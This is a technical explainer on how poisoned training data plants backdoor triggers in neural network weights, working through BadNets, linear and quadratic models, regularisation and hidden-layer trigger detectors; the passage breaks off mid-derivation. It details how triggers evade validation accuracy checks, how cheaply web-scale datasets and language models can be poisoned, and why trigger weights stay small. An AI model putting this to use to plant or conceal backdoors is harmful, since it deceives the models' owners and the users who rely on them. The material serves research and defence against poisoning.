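# How backdoor shortcuts appear in the learned weights of neural networks trained on poisoned data

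## What a backdoor is and how poisoned data plants one

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a neural network produce an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. When the trigger is absent, the network behaves almost as if it had no backdoor. A trigger can be a patch of coloured pixels in the corner of a photograph or an unusual phrase in a piece of text. The attacker often plants the backdoor by altering a few of the training examples rather than the network itself. The network then learns the rule from these poisoned examples during ordinary training.

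Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, compare this with a backdoor in ordinary software, where malicious code lets in anyone with a secret password while the program runs normally for everybody else. A network backdoor behaves similarly but is built differently. A programmer can in principle find the extra code in a program and delete it, whereas the rule in a network is stored among the same numbers the network uses for its legitimate task.

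### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that classifies images takes in an image as a list of pixel values, combines them with its weights, and outputs a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

The simplest case is a linear classifier. To choose between two classes, written +1 and −1, it multiplies each input value by that input's weight, adds up the products and a constant c to get f(x) = w·x + c, and outputs the sign of the total. Such a model is easy to interpret. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, point out that in a linear model each input has the same importance for every example, and that the size of its weight shows that importance.

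Training uses labelled examples to choose the weights. A loss function measures how far the output is from the label y, for instance by half the squared difference, ½(f(x) − y)². Gradient descent calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. In the linear classifier, the step for one example changes weight i in proportion to (y − f(x))·xᵢ, the remaining error times the input value that the weight multiplies. An input value of zero therefore leaves its weight unchanged.

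A hidden layer sits between the input and the output. Each of its units takes its own weighted sum of the pixels and passes the result through a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output layer uses the units' values instead of the pixels. A unit can therefore stay at zero for most images and respond strongly to one pattern. Gradient descent adjusts the hidden weights together with the rest. A hidden layer also makes the weights harder to interpret, because the pixels that matter can differ from one image to the next.

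### A red square on a horse

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, illustrate the attack with a small red square. An attacker paints the square onto a few photographs in a labelled set and changes their labels to "dog", the target class, whatever the pictures show. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they altered a random 1% this way, with a different target class. The poison fraction, p, was therefore 0.01, and the poison count was 500. The trigger strength, a, is how much the square changes a picture.

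Someone who doesn't know about the squares then trains a network on the whole set in the usual way. The clean pictures move the weights toward the intended task. The poisoned pictures show different things, such as a ship or a frog, but all carry the label "dog". Their contents don't help predict that label, and thousands of clean pictures of ships and frogs contradict it. But the poisoned pictures all contain the red square, so any change in the weights that raises the "dog" score when a red square is present lowers the loss on all of them. The same change barely affects the loss on the clean pictures, which hardly ever contain a red square. Gradient descent uses only the inputs and labels, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes false labels from true ones.

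This shows only that the rule would fit the training set. A large network could also fit the 500 false labels by memorising each picture, and then a square on a new photograph would have no effect. In practice, networks tend to learn the square instead. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) found that the simplest path through a network took up the backdoor within the first few passes over the data. Photographs that were not used in training can confirm that a network has learned the rule, because it labels a new photograph of a horse "horse" but labels the same photograph "dog" once the red square is added.

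Repeating that test over many pictures gives two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, write both out for a two-class problem in which the attacker wants the answer −1 and the trigger shifts an input by a in a direction v:

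clean accuracy = ½ [P(f(x) > 0 | class +1) + P(f(x) < 0 | class −1)]

attack success rate = P(f(x + a·v) < 0 | class +1)

The second formula uses only inputs from the class that the attacker wants to convert. Inputs from other classes don't show whether the backdoor works, such as a picture of a dog that the model still labels "dog" after someone has painted a square on it.

A backdoor goes unnoticed only if clean accuracy and attack success rate are both high. A network that answers "dog" to everything has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%, so its owner would reject it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, assume that the owner keeps back some validation examples and accepts the network only if its accuracy on them reaches a set level. Those examples carry no red squares, so a backdoored network passes. In language models,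 the trigger is a phrase in the prompt, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions.

Besides these two, a third number should measure what the same trigger does to a network trained on clean data, because some patterns push inputs toward the target class without any poisoning. Seddik and Seddik show this in their formulas and decline to call it a backdoor.

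### BadNets

Gu and colleagues established the idea in August 2017 because they were worried about outsourced training. Training a large network could take weeks on many processors, so people paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a ready-made network, and whoever did the training could return weights that contained a backdoor. The customer usually specifies the architecture, so an attacker usually can't add a second network to detect the trigger and a last layer that lets it overrule the first. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether one ordinary network could do both the task and the trigger detection, and whether training on poisoned examples would produce the weights for it.

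The attack worked on handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. In every case, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label.

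BadNets also backdoored a detector for US traffic signs, using a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs carrying one as speed-limit signs. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

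In the traffic-sign experiment, average accuracy on clean images hid a large drop in one class. The average was 90.0% for the network trained on clean data and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored networks. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, was only 76.3% for the network with the bomb as its trigger, compared with 88.3% for the network trained on clean data. An owner who checked each class separately would have had grounds for suspicion.

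In a variant of the experiment, the yellow square sticker was meant to produce a wrong answer, no matter which one. The clean network's accuracy fell from 90.0% on signs without the sticker to 82.0% on signs with it, but the backdoored network got only 1.3% of the signs with the sticker right. Most of the effect therefore came from the backdoor, with a small part due to the sticker itself.

The attacker in *BadNets* trains the network and can change anything, including the training settings. In the same year, Chen and colleagues studied a much weaker attacker in face recognition, who can only slip some examples into the training set and knows nothing about the network or the other data. About 50 poisoned pictures among some 600,000 (less than 0.01%) were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

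That weaker attacker is the more realistic one for networks that learn from the web. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways an outsider can poison training data, such as leaving corrupted pages where crawlers will collect them or sending bad samples to a chatbot or spam filter that learns from its users. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Some of the domains in those addresses expire, and whoever buys them controls what later users download from them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, for $60. Such a buyer could replace the images but not the captions, and so would have less power than the red-square attacker. When they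 wrote the paper, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

### The same thing by accident

Networks can learn shortcuts even when nobody has tampered with the data, because gradient descent responds to any pattern that goes along with a label, and training sets contain many patterns unrelated to the task. A shortcut feature is a pattern that predicts the training labels but isn't part of what the network is supposed to learn. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons on pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes changed places, because it had learned the locations. They also describe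 a real pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize a metal token marking X-rays from a particular hospital.

A watermark can act as an accidental version of a planted trigger. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs used for an image-recognition contest, about one in five horse pictures carries a small source tag. The organisers had gathered the photographs automatically from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the contestants noticed the tags for many years. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an older type of classifier that used Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of image patches. It scored very well on horses but relied mainly on the tag. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the evidence for "horse" dropped sharply, and when they added it to a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car"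 to "horse".

A deep network that they had fine-tuned on the same photographs hardly reacted to the missing tag; its decisions rested on the horse and rider. So a pattern in the data is only an opportunity for a shortcut, and the choice of model matters too. (The deep network was not innocent either. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the borders of the picture.)

Another kind of watermark has affected far more networks. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random strings of Chinese characters to 998 pictures from ImageNet, the collection most image networks of the time were trained on, and checked which output classes of 20 common networks reacted. Researchers already knew of a link between such characters and the class "carton". Bykov and colleagues also found one for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and in GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 classes were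 sensitive to the characters.

A planted trigger differs from the horse tag in two ways that matter for the weights. The tagged pictures show horses, so a network can fit the label from either the tag or the animal. When a poisoned picture shows a frog labeled "dog", the network can't fit the label from the animal, because the frog's features don't match it. The horse tag also appears in the contest's test pictures, where it raises the score, while the red square never appears in the owner's test pictures and so barely changes the score.

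Some researchers also use the word "backdoor" for shortcuts that nobody planted. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of models that read program code, calls backdoors "natural" when they come from clean but biased data and "injected" when an attacker implants them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts to most known injected backdoors. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball" even if its training data were not poisoned, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about how the data are structured, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a feature that was already there. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to clean a dataset, but less of one for studying the mechanism, because in a poisoning experiment the researcher knows the trigger, decides how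 many examples carry it, and can train the same network again without them.

### Backdoors that do not come from data

Poisoning the training data is one of several ways to plant a backdoor. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that someone with access to a finished network can write a backdoor directly into its weights, without poisoned examples. Their attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time on four image tasks. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this model poisoning and reserves "data poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary controls part of the training set. Networks backdoored in these two ways can behave identically but may differ internally, because a person chooses where to put a handwritten backdoor, while gradient descent determines where one learned from poisoned examples ends up. The claims below about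 learned weights concern backdoors from poisoned data and may not apply to handwritten ones.

Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make an honestly trained network err. NIST calls this kind of attack evasion, and Gu and colleagues liken such inputs to bugs in a network that nobody has tampered with. The attacker must find a change that works on the existing weights, whereas in a backdoor attack the attacker picks the pattern first and training adjusts the weights to respond to it. A backdoor attack therefore needs access to both the training data and the input at test time.

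High success rates show that poisoning works, but they don't explain how. How does a pattern that appears in a handful of examples enter the weights of a linear classifier, where we can follow the algebra, and those of a network with hidden layers? How does its effect grow with the number of poisoned examples? Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for language models of very different sizes, so does the share of the training set matter, or the absolute count? How can someone who has only the finished network, and perhaps one suspicious input, detect the trigger?

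## How poisoned examples put the trigger into the weights of a linear classifier

A trigger can change a linear classifier's answer only through the weights on the input values that the trigger alters, so a backdoor must show up in those weights. The algebra is simple enough to predict how large they become. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for a broad family of linear classifiers. The smallest of these has two weights, and its solution takes half a page.

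### Two classes and two directions

Each example has two coordinates. The first, x₁, carries the signal: it averages +1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1. The second, x₂, runs along the trigger direction and averages zero in both classes. Both coordinates also contain random noise with a variance of 1. The two classes are equally common, and there are enough examples for averages over the training set to match the true averages. The loss is again half the squared error. The classifier has no constant term, so its output is

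f(x) = s·x₁ + t·x₂

where s is the signal weight and t is the trigger weight.

The attacker wants the classifier to output +1. They take examples from class −1 that make up a share p of the whole training set, add a to x₂ in each, and change their labels to +1. The poisoned examples lie around the point (−1, a), with the signal of class −1 but the label +1. The worked example uses p = 0.05 and a = 2, so one training example in twenty carries the trigger, and the trigger is twice the standard deviation of the noise.

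A real trigger is usually close to perpendicular to the signal, though rarely exactly so. In a space with many dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.02, where 1 means the same direction. Flynn and colleagues add that nobody designs a standard trigger, such as a small patch, to resemble a particular class.

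### The first push

On clean data, the best weights are s = 0.5 and t = 0. The trigger weight t is zero because x₂ is unrelated to the label. The signal weight s is 0.5 rather than 1 because x₁ is noisy, and a larger weight would amplify the noise along with the signal.

Suppose the classifier already has these weights when the poisoned examples are added to the training set. Gradient descent then changes the trigger weight in proportion to the average of (y − f(x))·x₂, where y − f(x) is the error. In clean examples, the error depends only on the label and x₁, while x₂ is noise that is positive as often as negative. The products average to zero, so clean examples don't change the trigger weight on average. In poisoned examples, the classifier outputs −0.5 on average but the label is +1, so the average error is 1.5. Since x₂ averages a in these examples, the product averages 1.5a. Poisoned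 examples make up a share p of the training set, so the average over the whole set is 1.5pa, or 0.15 in the worked case.

A small minority of poisoned examples can move the trigger's weight because the clean examples, although they outnumber the poisoned ones nineteen to one, contribute nothing to its updates.

The poisoned examples also affect the intended task, because they pair a negative signal with a positive label. This pushes the signal weight down by 2p, or 0.1. Here the clean examples do counteract this push, because any departure from s = 0.5 raises the error on them.

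### Where the weights settle

The pushes change as the weights move. A growing trigger weight reduces the error on the poisoned examples, so they push less. It also lets the noise in x₂ into the output for clean examples, and these begin to push the weight back toward zero. Training comes to rest where the average push on each weight is zero, which gives two equations:

2s − pa·t = 1 − 2p

−pa·s + (1 + pa²)·t = pa

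The numbers in front of the weights are averages over the poisoned training set. The average of x₁² is 2, half from the class averages and half from the noise. The average of x₂² is 1 + pa². The average of x₁·x₂ is −pa, and it comes entirely from the poisoned examples, the only ones in which the two coordinates are linked. The right-hand sides are the averages of the label times x₁ and the label times x₂. The solution is

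trigger weight: t = pa(3 − 2p) / (2 + p(2 − p)a²)

signal weight: s = ((1 − 2p)(1 + pa²) + p²a²) / (2 + p(2 − p)a²)

With p = 0.05 and a = 2, the trigger weight is 0.121 and the signal weight is 0.456. At these weights, the poisoned examples push the trigger weight up by 0.115 and the clean examples push it down by the same amount. The two formulas are a special case of the model of Flynn and colleagues, which also allows for unequal noise, other loss functions and limited data. Both weights depend on p and a, but the trigger weight does not always rise when they do.

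Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, use a two-stage calculation that makes the source of the trigger weight easier to see. First, fit the classifier without the trigger coordinate. The false labels alone lower the signal weight from 0.5 to 0.45, and the poisoned examples keep an average error of 1.45. Then add the trigger coordinate. Its weight is

t = (average of x₂ × leftover error) / (average square of the part of x₂ that x₁ cannot predict)

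In the worked case this is 0.145 / 1.195 = 0.121, as before. The trigger weight therefore measures how well the trigger matches the errors that the rest of the classifier cannot remove.

In the last stage of the calculation, the signal weight recovers slightly, from 0.45 to 0.456. The trigger now accounts for some of the false labels, so those labels reduce the signal weight less. The mislabelled examples therefore do slightly less damage to the intended task than they would without the shortcut.

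### From weights to wrong answers

A trigger weight of 0.121 makes only a weak backdoor. Adding the trigger to an input from class −1 raises the output by 0.121 × 2 = 0.24, but the output starts at −0.46 on average, so the signal usually outweighs the trigger and the output stays negative. The attack success rate is 33%, compared with 16% for the same trigger on a classifier trained on clean data. Poisoning lowers clean accuracy from 84.1% to 83.3%.

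If the noise is removed from x₂ to imitate the corner pixel in *BadNets*, x₂ is exactly zero in clean examples and exactly a in poisoned ones. Clean examples then no longer limit the trigger weight, which grows until the average output on the poisoned examples equals their label. The weight settles at 0.744, about six times its value with noise. The attack success rate is 98%, and clean accuracy is 84.1%, the same as without poisoning.

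Flynn and colleagues prove the general version for squared loss. At a given trigger strength, the trigger weight is largest along the direction in which the data vary least. The two versions have the same number of poisoned examples and equally large triggers, but they differ in how much a weight in the trigger's direction increases the loss on clean examples.

### The patch in the weights of trained classifiers

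A linear classifier of digit images has one weight per pixel for each of the ten digits, so we can display each digit's weights as a picture and look for the trigger directly. Granziol and Flynn poisoned 10% of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, by adding a small bright square at the bottom right and changing the labels to 0. They fitted a linear regression to the digits with the square blacked out, then again with the square visible. The square appeared in the weight picture for 0, the target class.

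The trigger should be faint in the weight pictures for the digits 1 to 9. Training raises the score for 0 on every poisoned image, so all of these images push the same weights in the picture for 0. Training also lowers the score for each image's true digit, but the true digits differ, so this opposing push is divided among the other nine pictures.

When the trigger was a single pixel, making it visible to the classifier raised accuracy on the poisoned training set from 77.5% to 86.6%, with the false labels counted as correct. The extra pixel let the classifier fit most of the false labels, while accuracy on clean test digits barely changed, from 85.5% to 86.0%. The two-stage formula predicted that the squared error would drop by 0.85043, and it dropped by 0.85040. The formula is exact for squared loss, so this agreement mainly confirms that the computation was right.

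Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, trained the classifier on MNIST by ordinary gradient descent with p = 0.1 and compared its weights with the formula's prediction. The two differed only by what looked like a small amount of noise, and the patch dominated the weights of the target class.

These weights can produce a working backdoor. Granziol and Flynn also trained a softmax regression, a linear classifier that turns its ten scores into probabilities. They put a small cross on 10% of the digits other than 0, about 9% of the training set. Test accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 87.8%. The trigger worked on 79.8% of the images that both the clean and the poisoned classifier got right without it.

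In *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2022), Cinà, Grosse and colleagues had earlier found the same effect in support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that try to leave a wide gap between the two classes. They trained one SVM to tell 7s from 1s on 1,500 images, 10% of which they had poisoned with a random 3×3 patch in the lower right corner. Its weights were larger overall than those of an SVM trained on clean images, and especially high in that corner.

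Cinà and colleagues' picture for aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, with an 8×8 patch, also has high values in the lower right. It is less direct evidence because that SVM used features computed by AlexNet, an existing image network, rather than pixels. The picture shows how strongly the SVM's output reacts to each pixel through those features. They chose a patch in a fixed position because its influence is easy to see. They note that a faint pattern spread over the whole image is harder to spot in such pictures, even though it enters the weights in the same way.

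In their experiments, Cinà and colleagues also needed a different trigger for each direction to turn each class into the other. This is a limit of linear classifiers, because a single weight cannot raise the output for 7s and lower it for 1s, or the reverse. In the hand-worked example, adding the same trigger to class +1 and relabelling those examples −1 would push the trigger weight by −1.5pa, which would cancel the push from the other class.

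### Measuring how far the weights move

Pictures do not give a number, so Cinà and colleagues defined two. They multiplied the loss on the poisoned examples by a factor β and raised it from 0, where those examples have no influence, to 1, where they count in full. If w₀ stands for the weights at β = 0 and w for the weights at some later value, the two measures are

weight norm: ρ = ‖w‖

change of angle: ν = ½(1 − w₀·w / (‖w₀‖ ‖w‖))

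The norm measures the overall size of the weights and is the square root of the sum of their squares. The change of angle is 0 if the weights still point in their original direction, ½ if they have turned by a right angle and 1 if they have reversed.

In the hand-worked example with noise in both directions, poisoning turns the weight vector by about 15 degrees (ν = 0.02), and its norm falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.47. Without noise along the trigger, the vector turns by 57 degrees (ν = 0.23) and its norm rises to 0.89. Cinà and colleagues trained SVMs, logistic classifiers and ridge classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The norm generally grew as these classifiers learned the backdoor, as it does in the example without noise along the trigger.

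The exception was 5s against 2s on MNIST. Cinà and colleagues explain that the clean classifier was already complex and did not have to become more so. A large norm is therefore weak evidence of poisoning without a clean classifier for comparison. In the noisy version of the example, the trigger enters the weights even though the norm shrinks.

### Why strong regularisation limits the shortcut

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, usually ½λ‖w‖², where λ sets its strength. Most of the linear classifiers needed a larger norm to learn the backdoor, so learning it also increases the penalty. If λ is large enough, this increase outweighs the reduction in loss on the poisoned examples.

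Regularisation limits the shortcut by shrinking the trigger weight more than the signal weight. Shrinking both by the same factor would change no answer, because the answer depends only on the sign of the output. In the two equations, the penalty adds λ to the 2 in front of the signal weight and to the 1 + pa² in front of the trigger weight. In the worked case, 1 + pa² is only 1.2, so adding λ increases it by a larger proportion. The ratio of trigger weight to signal weight falls from 0.27 without regularisation to 0.20 at λ = 1, and approaches 0.11 as λ grows.

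Without noise along the trigger, the number in front of the trigger weight is just pa², or 0.2, and the penalty bites much harder. The formulas of Flynn and colleagues give these values for p = 0.05 and a = 2:

| Training data | λ | Signal weight | Trigger weight | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 84.1% | 16% |
| Poisoned, noise along the trigger | 0 | 0.456 | 0.121 | 83.3% | 33% |
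| Poisoned, noise along the trigger | 1 | 0.302 | 0.059 | 83.7% | 28% |
| Poisoned, no noise along the trigger | 0 | 0.487 | 0.744 | 84.1% | 98% |
| Poisoned, no noise along the trigger | 1 | 0.304 | 0.109 | 84.1% | 39% |

In the last two rows, attack success drops sharply with no loss of clean accuracy. Cinà and colleagues found a similar range of settings in trained classifiers. With enough regularisation, accuracy on clean images stayed high and most triggered images were still classified correctly. The range was narrower for larger or more visible triggers, and beyond it, extra protection reduced accuracy. They advise regularising as much as possible while accepting a small loss of accuracy.

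They also looked at which training images most influenced the answer for a randomly chosen test image. For complex classifiers, but not for simple ones, many of the seven most influential images carried the trigger. This fits the idea that a strongly constrained classifier draws little on the poisoned examples.

In Granziol and Flynn's theoretical model, however, stronger regularisation always lowers the trigger weight but does not always lower the attack success rate. With values typical of MNIST and about 1% of the data poisoned, the success rate tended to rise as regularisation increased. In their experiments with a deep network on CIFAR-10, weaker regularisation also sometimes coincided with a less successful attack.

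The two results are compatible because the models differ. Granziol and Flynn's data have no class signal, only random inputs with arbitrary labels, so the trigger competes with the random scatter that a limited training set leaves in all the other weights. Regularisation shrinks both the scatter and the trigger weight, and if the scatter shrinks faster, the trigger determines the prediction more often. The hand-worked example has a class signal but no scatter, because it assumes unlimited data.

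In real classifiers, both the class signal and random scatter affect the output. Flynn and colleagues measured their shares in a linear classifier trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with p = 0.05. On clean images, the class signal accounted for 80% of the variance in the output and random scatter for 20%. The trigger weight contributed less than 0.5%, which also explains why the classifier's owner would notice so little. With that much scatter, regularisation can help or hurt depending on the data, so Cinà and colleagues' finding is better read as a common tendency than as a guarantee.

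### Learning the trigger without larger weights

Cinà and colleagues found one kind of classifier that often learned the backdoor without any growth in its norm: an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Such a classifier has no fixed weight per pixel. It stores training examples and computes its output by comparing a new input with them:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ·k(x, xᵢ), where k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2ℓ²)

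Each stored example xᵢ has a coefficient αᵢ and an influence that fades with distance. At distance ℓ, the example has 61% of its full effect, and at 3ℓ it has 1%. A small ℓ makes the classifier very flexible because each example affects only its close neighbours.

Poisoned examples add their own terms to this sum. Granziol works out the effect for a related method, kernel ridge regression, when m nearly identical poisoned examples sit at a point z with the label +1. They raise the output at x by about

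k(x, z)·m / (nλ + m)

where n is the size of the training set. The change is large near z and almost nothing far away. A linear classifier has to find one trigger weight that can overrule the signal wherever the trigger appears, while the same weight also acts on every clean input that varies in that direction. A flexible kernel classifier can raise its output around the triggered examples and leave the rest alone.

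The formula explains the SVM result only in outline. It assumes that the poisoned examples form a tight cluster away from the clean ones, but a 7 with a small patch in the corner resembles other 7s much more than it resembles a patched picture of something else. Cinà and colleagues' measurements still follow the expected pattern. With a small ℓ and weak regularisation, the SVM was flexible enough to fit the poisoned examples without needing a larger norm. With a large ℓ, each example influenced distant inputs, so the SVM behaved much like a linear classifier, and its norm grew as it learned the trigger.

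## How a network with hidden layers builds a trigger detector

A network with a hidden layer can use a trigger detector instead of a single trigger weight. The detector is a unit, or a group of units, that responds mainly to the trigger. The output layer can then turn that response into the attacker's answer.

A feature is the quantity that a hidden unit computes from the input. Training can leave the features at their random starting values and fit only the output layer, or it can change the features, which is called feature learning. A model with one hidden unit is enough to show why this difference matters for backdoors.

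### The quadratic neuron

Seddik and Seddik add one term to a linear classifier and call the result a quadratic neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The first and last terms together form the linear classifier. The middle term is half the curvature β times the square of how far the input lies along a feature direction u. The neuron is linear when β is zero, while a large β raises the output for inputs that lie far along u in either direction.

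The two-weight example from the linear case carries over, with the signal along x₁, a trigger of strength a along x₂, and poisoned examples taken from class −1 and relabelled +1. (Seddik and Seddik use the opposite signs and count poisoned examples as a share of the class they come from, which is twice p.)

On clean data, the curvature is exactly zero for every feature direction. Along each direction, the two classes have averages m and −m with the same noise around them. Squaring removes the sign, so the squared values have the same distribution in both classes and cannot help predict the label. A neuron of this kind trained on clean data therefore contains no detector.

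Suppose u points along the trigger, so that u·x is x₂. The squared feature x₂² averages 1 in clean examples and 1 + a² in poisoned ones, which is 17 for a trigger of strength a = 4. The squared feature now separates the poisoned examples, which the linear part gets wrong, from the clean ones.

The two-stage calculation used for the trigger weight also gives the size of the curvature. The feature is ½x₂². In poisoned examples it exceeds its clean average by ½a², the error left over by the clean classifier averages 1.5, and the poisoned share is p, so the average product is 0.75pa². The variance of the feature in clean data is ½. Dividing one by the other gives

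β ≈ 1.5pa²

which agrees with Seddik and Seddik's formula for small p. Twice as many poisoned examples produce twice the curvature.

### Why the feature has to point at the trigger

A feature direction rarely coincides with the trigger. Let h be the overlap between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The trigger then moves the feature by ah instead of a. For a feature direction perpendicular to the signal, the curvature becomes

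β ≈ 1.5p(ah)²

With no overlap, the curvature stays at zero no matter how many poisoned examples there are. The squared feature has the same distribution in triggered and clean inputs, so it does not help tell them apart.

A randomly chosen direction comes close to this case, since its overlap with the trigger is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. The detector's effect on a triggered input scales with the fourth power of this overlap, with two factors coming from the curvature and two from the feature itself. The effect is therefore about ten million times weaker for a random direction than for a perfectly aligned one. Seddik and Seddik conclude that a quadratic neuron with a frozen random direction is practically a linear classifier when the input has many dimensions.

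That argument concerns a single neuron. A wide network with frozen features has thousands of random units, and its output layer can combine many weak responses into a stronger one. Frozen features should therefore make a detector harder to build, but not impossible. Seddik and Seddik also trained an ordinary network with frozen features and with learned features, on synthetic data and three image datasets. The version with learned features needed a smaller trigger at every poison fraction they tried.

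### The fourth power

The trigger raises the output in two ways. Through the linear part, it adds the trigger weight times a. That weight is about 1.5pa when poisoned examples are rare, so the contribution is

linear part: 1.5pa × a = 1.5pa²

Through the squared feature, with u along the trigger, it adds half the curvature times a²:

detector: ½ × 1.5pa² × a² = 0.75pa⁴

The trigger strength, a, affects each part's contribution twice, once during training and again at test time. The linear part's contribution therefore grows as a², while the detector's grows as a⁴ because the detector squares a each time. Doubling the trigger strength multiplies the linear contribution by 4 and the detector's by 16. When the trigger is weaker than about 1.4 times the noise, the linear part contributes more.

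These formulas overstate the effect when poisoned examples are common or the trigger is strong. At p = 0.05 and a = 2, the approximation gives a curvature of 0.30, but the exact solution is 0.126. A growing detector reduces the error on the poisoned examples, and these examples also increase the spread of x₂², which makes a large curvature more costly. Seddik and Seddik's exact formulas give the following values at p = 0.05:

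| Trigger strength | Classifier | Trigger weight | Curvature | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Linear | 0.114 | 0 | 83.0% | 38% |
| 2 | Quadratic neuron | 0.084 | 0.126 | 83.1% | 51% |
| 4 | Linear | 0.155 | 0 | 82.6% | 68% |
| 4 | Quadratic neuron | 0.053 | 0.106 | 83.6% | 82% |

(The linear classifier reaches 38% at strength 2, rather than the earlier 33%, because it now has a constant term, which the false labels push toward +1.)

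The quadratic neuron has a smaller trigger weight than the linear classifier, yet its backdoor works better. At strength 4, the squared feature adds 0.85 to the output for a triggered input, while the trigger weight adds 0.21. Anyone who inspected only the linear weights would underestimate this backdoor. The neuron also lowers clean accuracy slightly less, and its advantage over the linear classifier grows as poisoned examples become rarer.

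### Does training find the trigger direction?

All of this assumes that u points in the direction with the largest possible overlap, which Seddik and Seddik set by hand. That direction is the trigger itself when the noise is equal in every direction, and otherwise a version of the trigger that gives more weight to input values that vary little in clean data. Setting u by hand keeps the algebra exact, but it assumes the result of feature learning instead of deriving it.

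We can expect training to turn u toward the trigger, because a gradient step changes u in proportion to the error times β(u·x)x, and in a poisoned example x contains the trigger. As the overlap between u and the trigger grows, it supports a larger curvature, which makes the next step bigger. The process needs some initial overlap, but a random direction nearly always has a little.

Seddik and Seddik checked the result by training all the weights together, including u, with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They used p = 0.05 and class averages 1.5 noise units from zero. The learned direction reached 0.95 of the maximum overlap at trigger strength 4, but only 0.64 at strength 16. A separate search for the direction with the lowest loss found the same overlaps, so the training procedure did not cause the shortfall.

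The lower figure, 0.64, supports the theory less strongly than they suggest. They roughly estimate that the detector dominates the linear part once the overlap exceeds about 0.56 in this setting, and 0.64 is only slightly higher. Since the search was confined to the plane of the signal and the trigger, an overlap of 0.64 with the trigger also implies an overlap of about 0.77 with the signal. The trigger detector can therefore respond to the ordinary classes as well, even in a model with one hidden unit.

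This does little harm to the attack. Gradient descent lowers the loss without using the attack's success rate, but the learned direction came within 3 percentage points of the highest success rate any direction could give. However, the check assumes unlimited data with Gaussian noise. Most real networks have many units, which usually replace negative values with zero instead of squaring them.

### One input against thousands

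Chan and Ong (2019) used units of that kind in an older example. In *Poison as a Cure*, they wrote down a network with three hidden units that classifies clean data correctly and also contains a backdoor. Its input has d ordinary values, each averaging η in class +1 and −η in class −1, plus one value that is only noise in clean data. The trigger sets that last value to ψ. Poisoned examples otherwise look like class −1 but are labeled +1.

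The first two units do the intended task. One computes the average of the ordinary values, and the other computes the negative of that average. Both replace negative results with zero, and their output weights are +1 and −1 respectively. The third unit uses only the trigger value. It computes (trigger value − c)/d and also replaces negative results with zero, so ordinary noise below the threshold c does not activate it.

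On a poisoned example, the unit for class −1 is still active and lowers the output by about η. The trigger unit has to outweigh it, which requires an output weight of

w₃ > ηd / (ψ − c)

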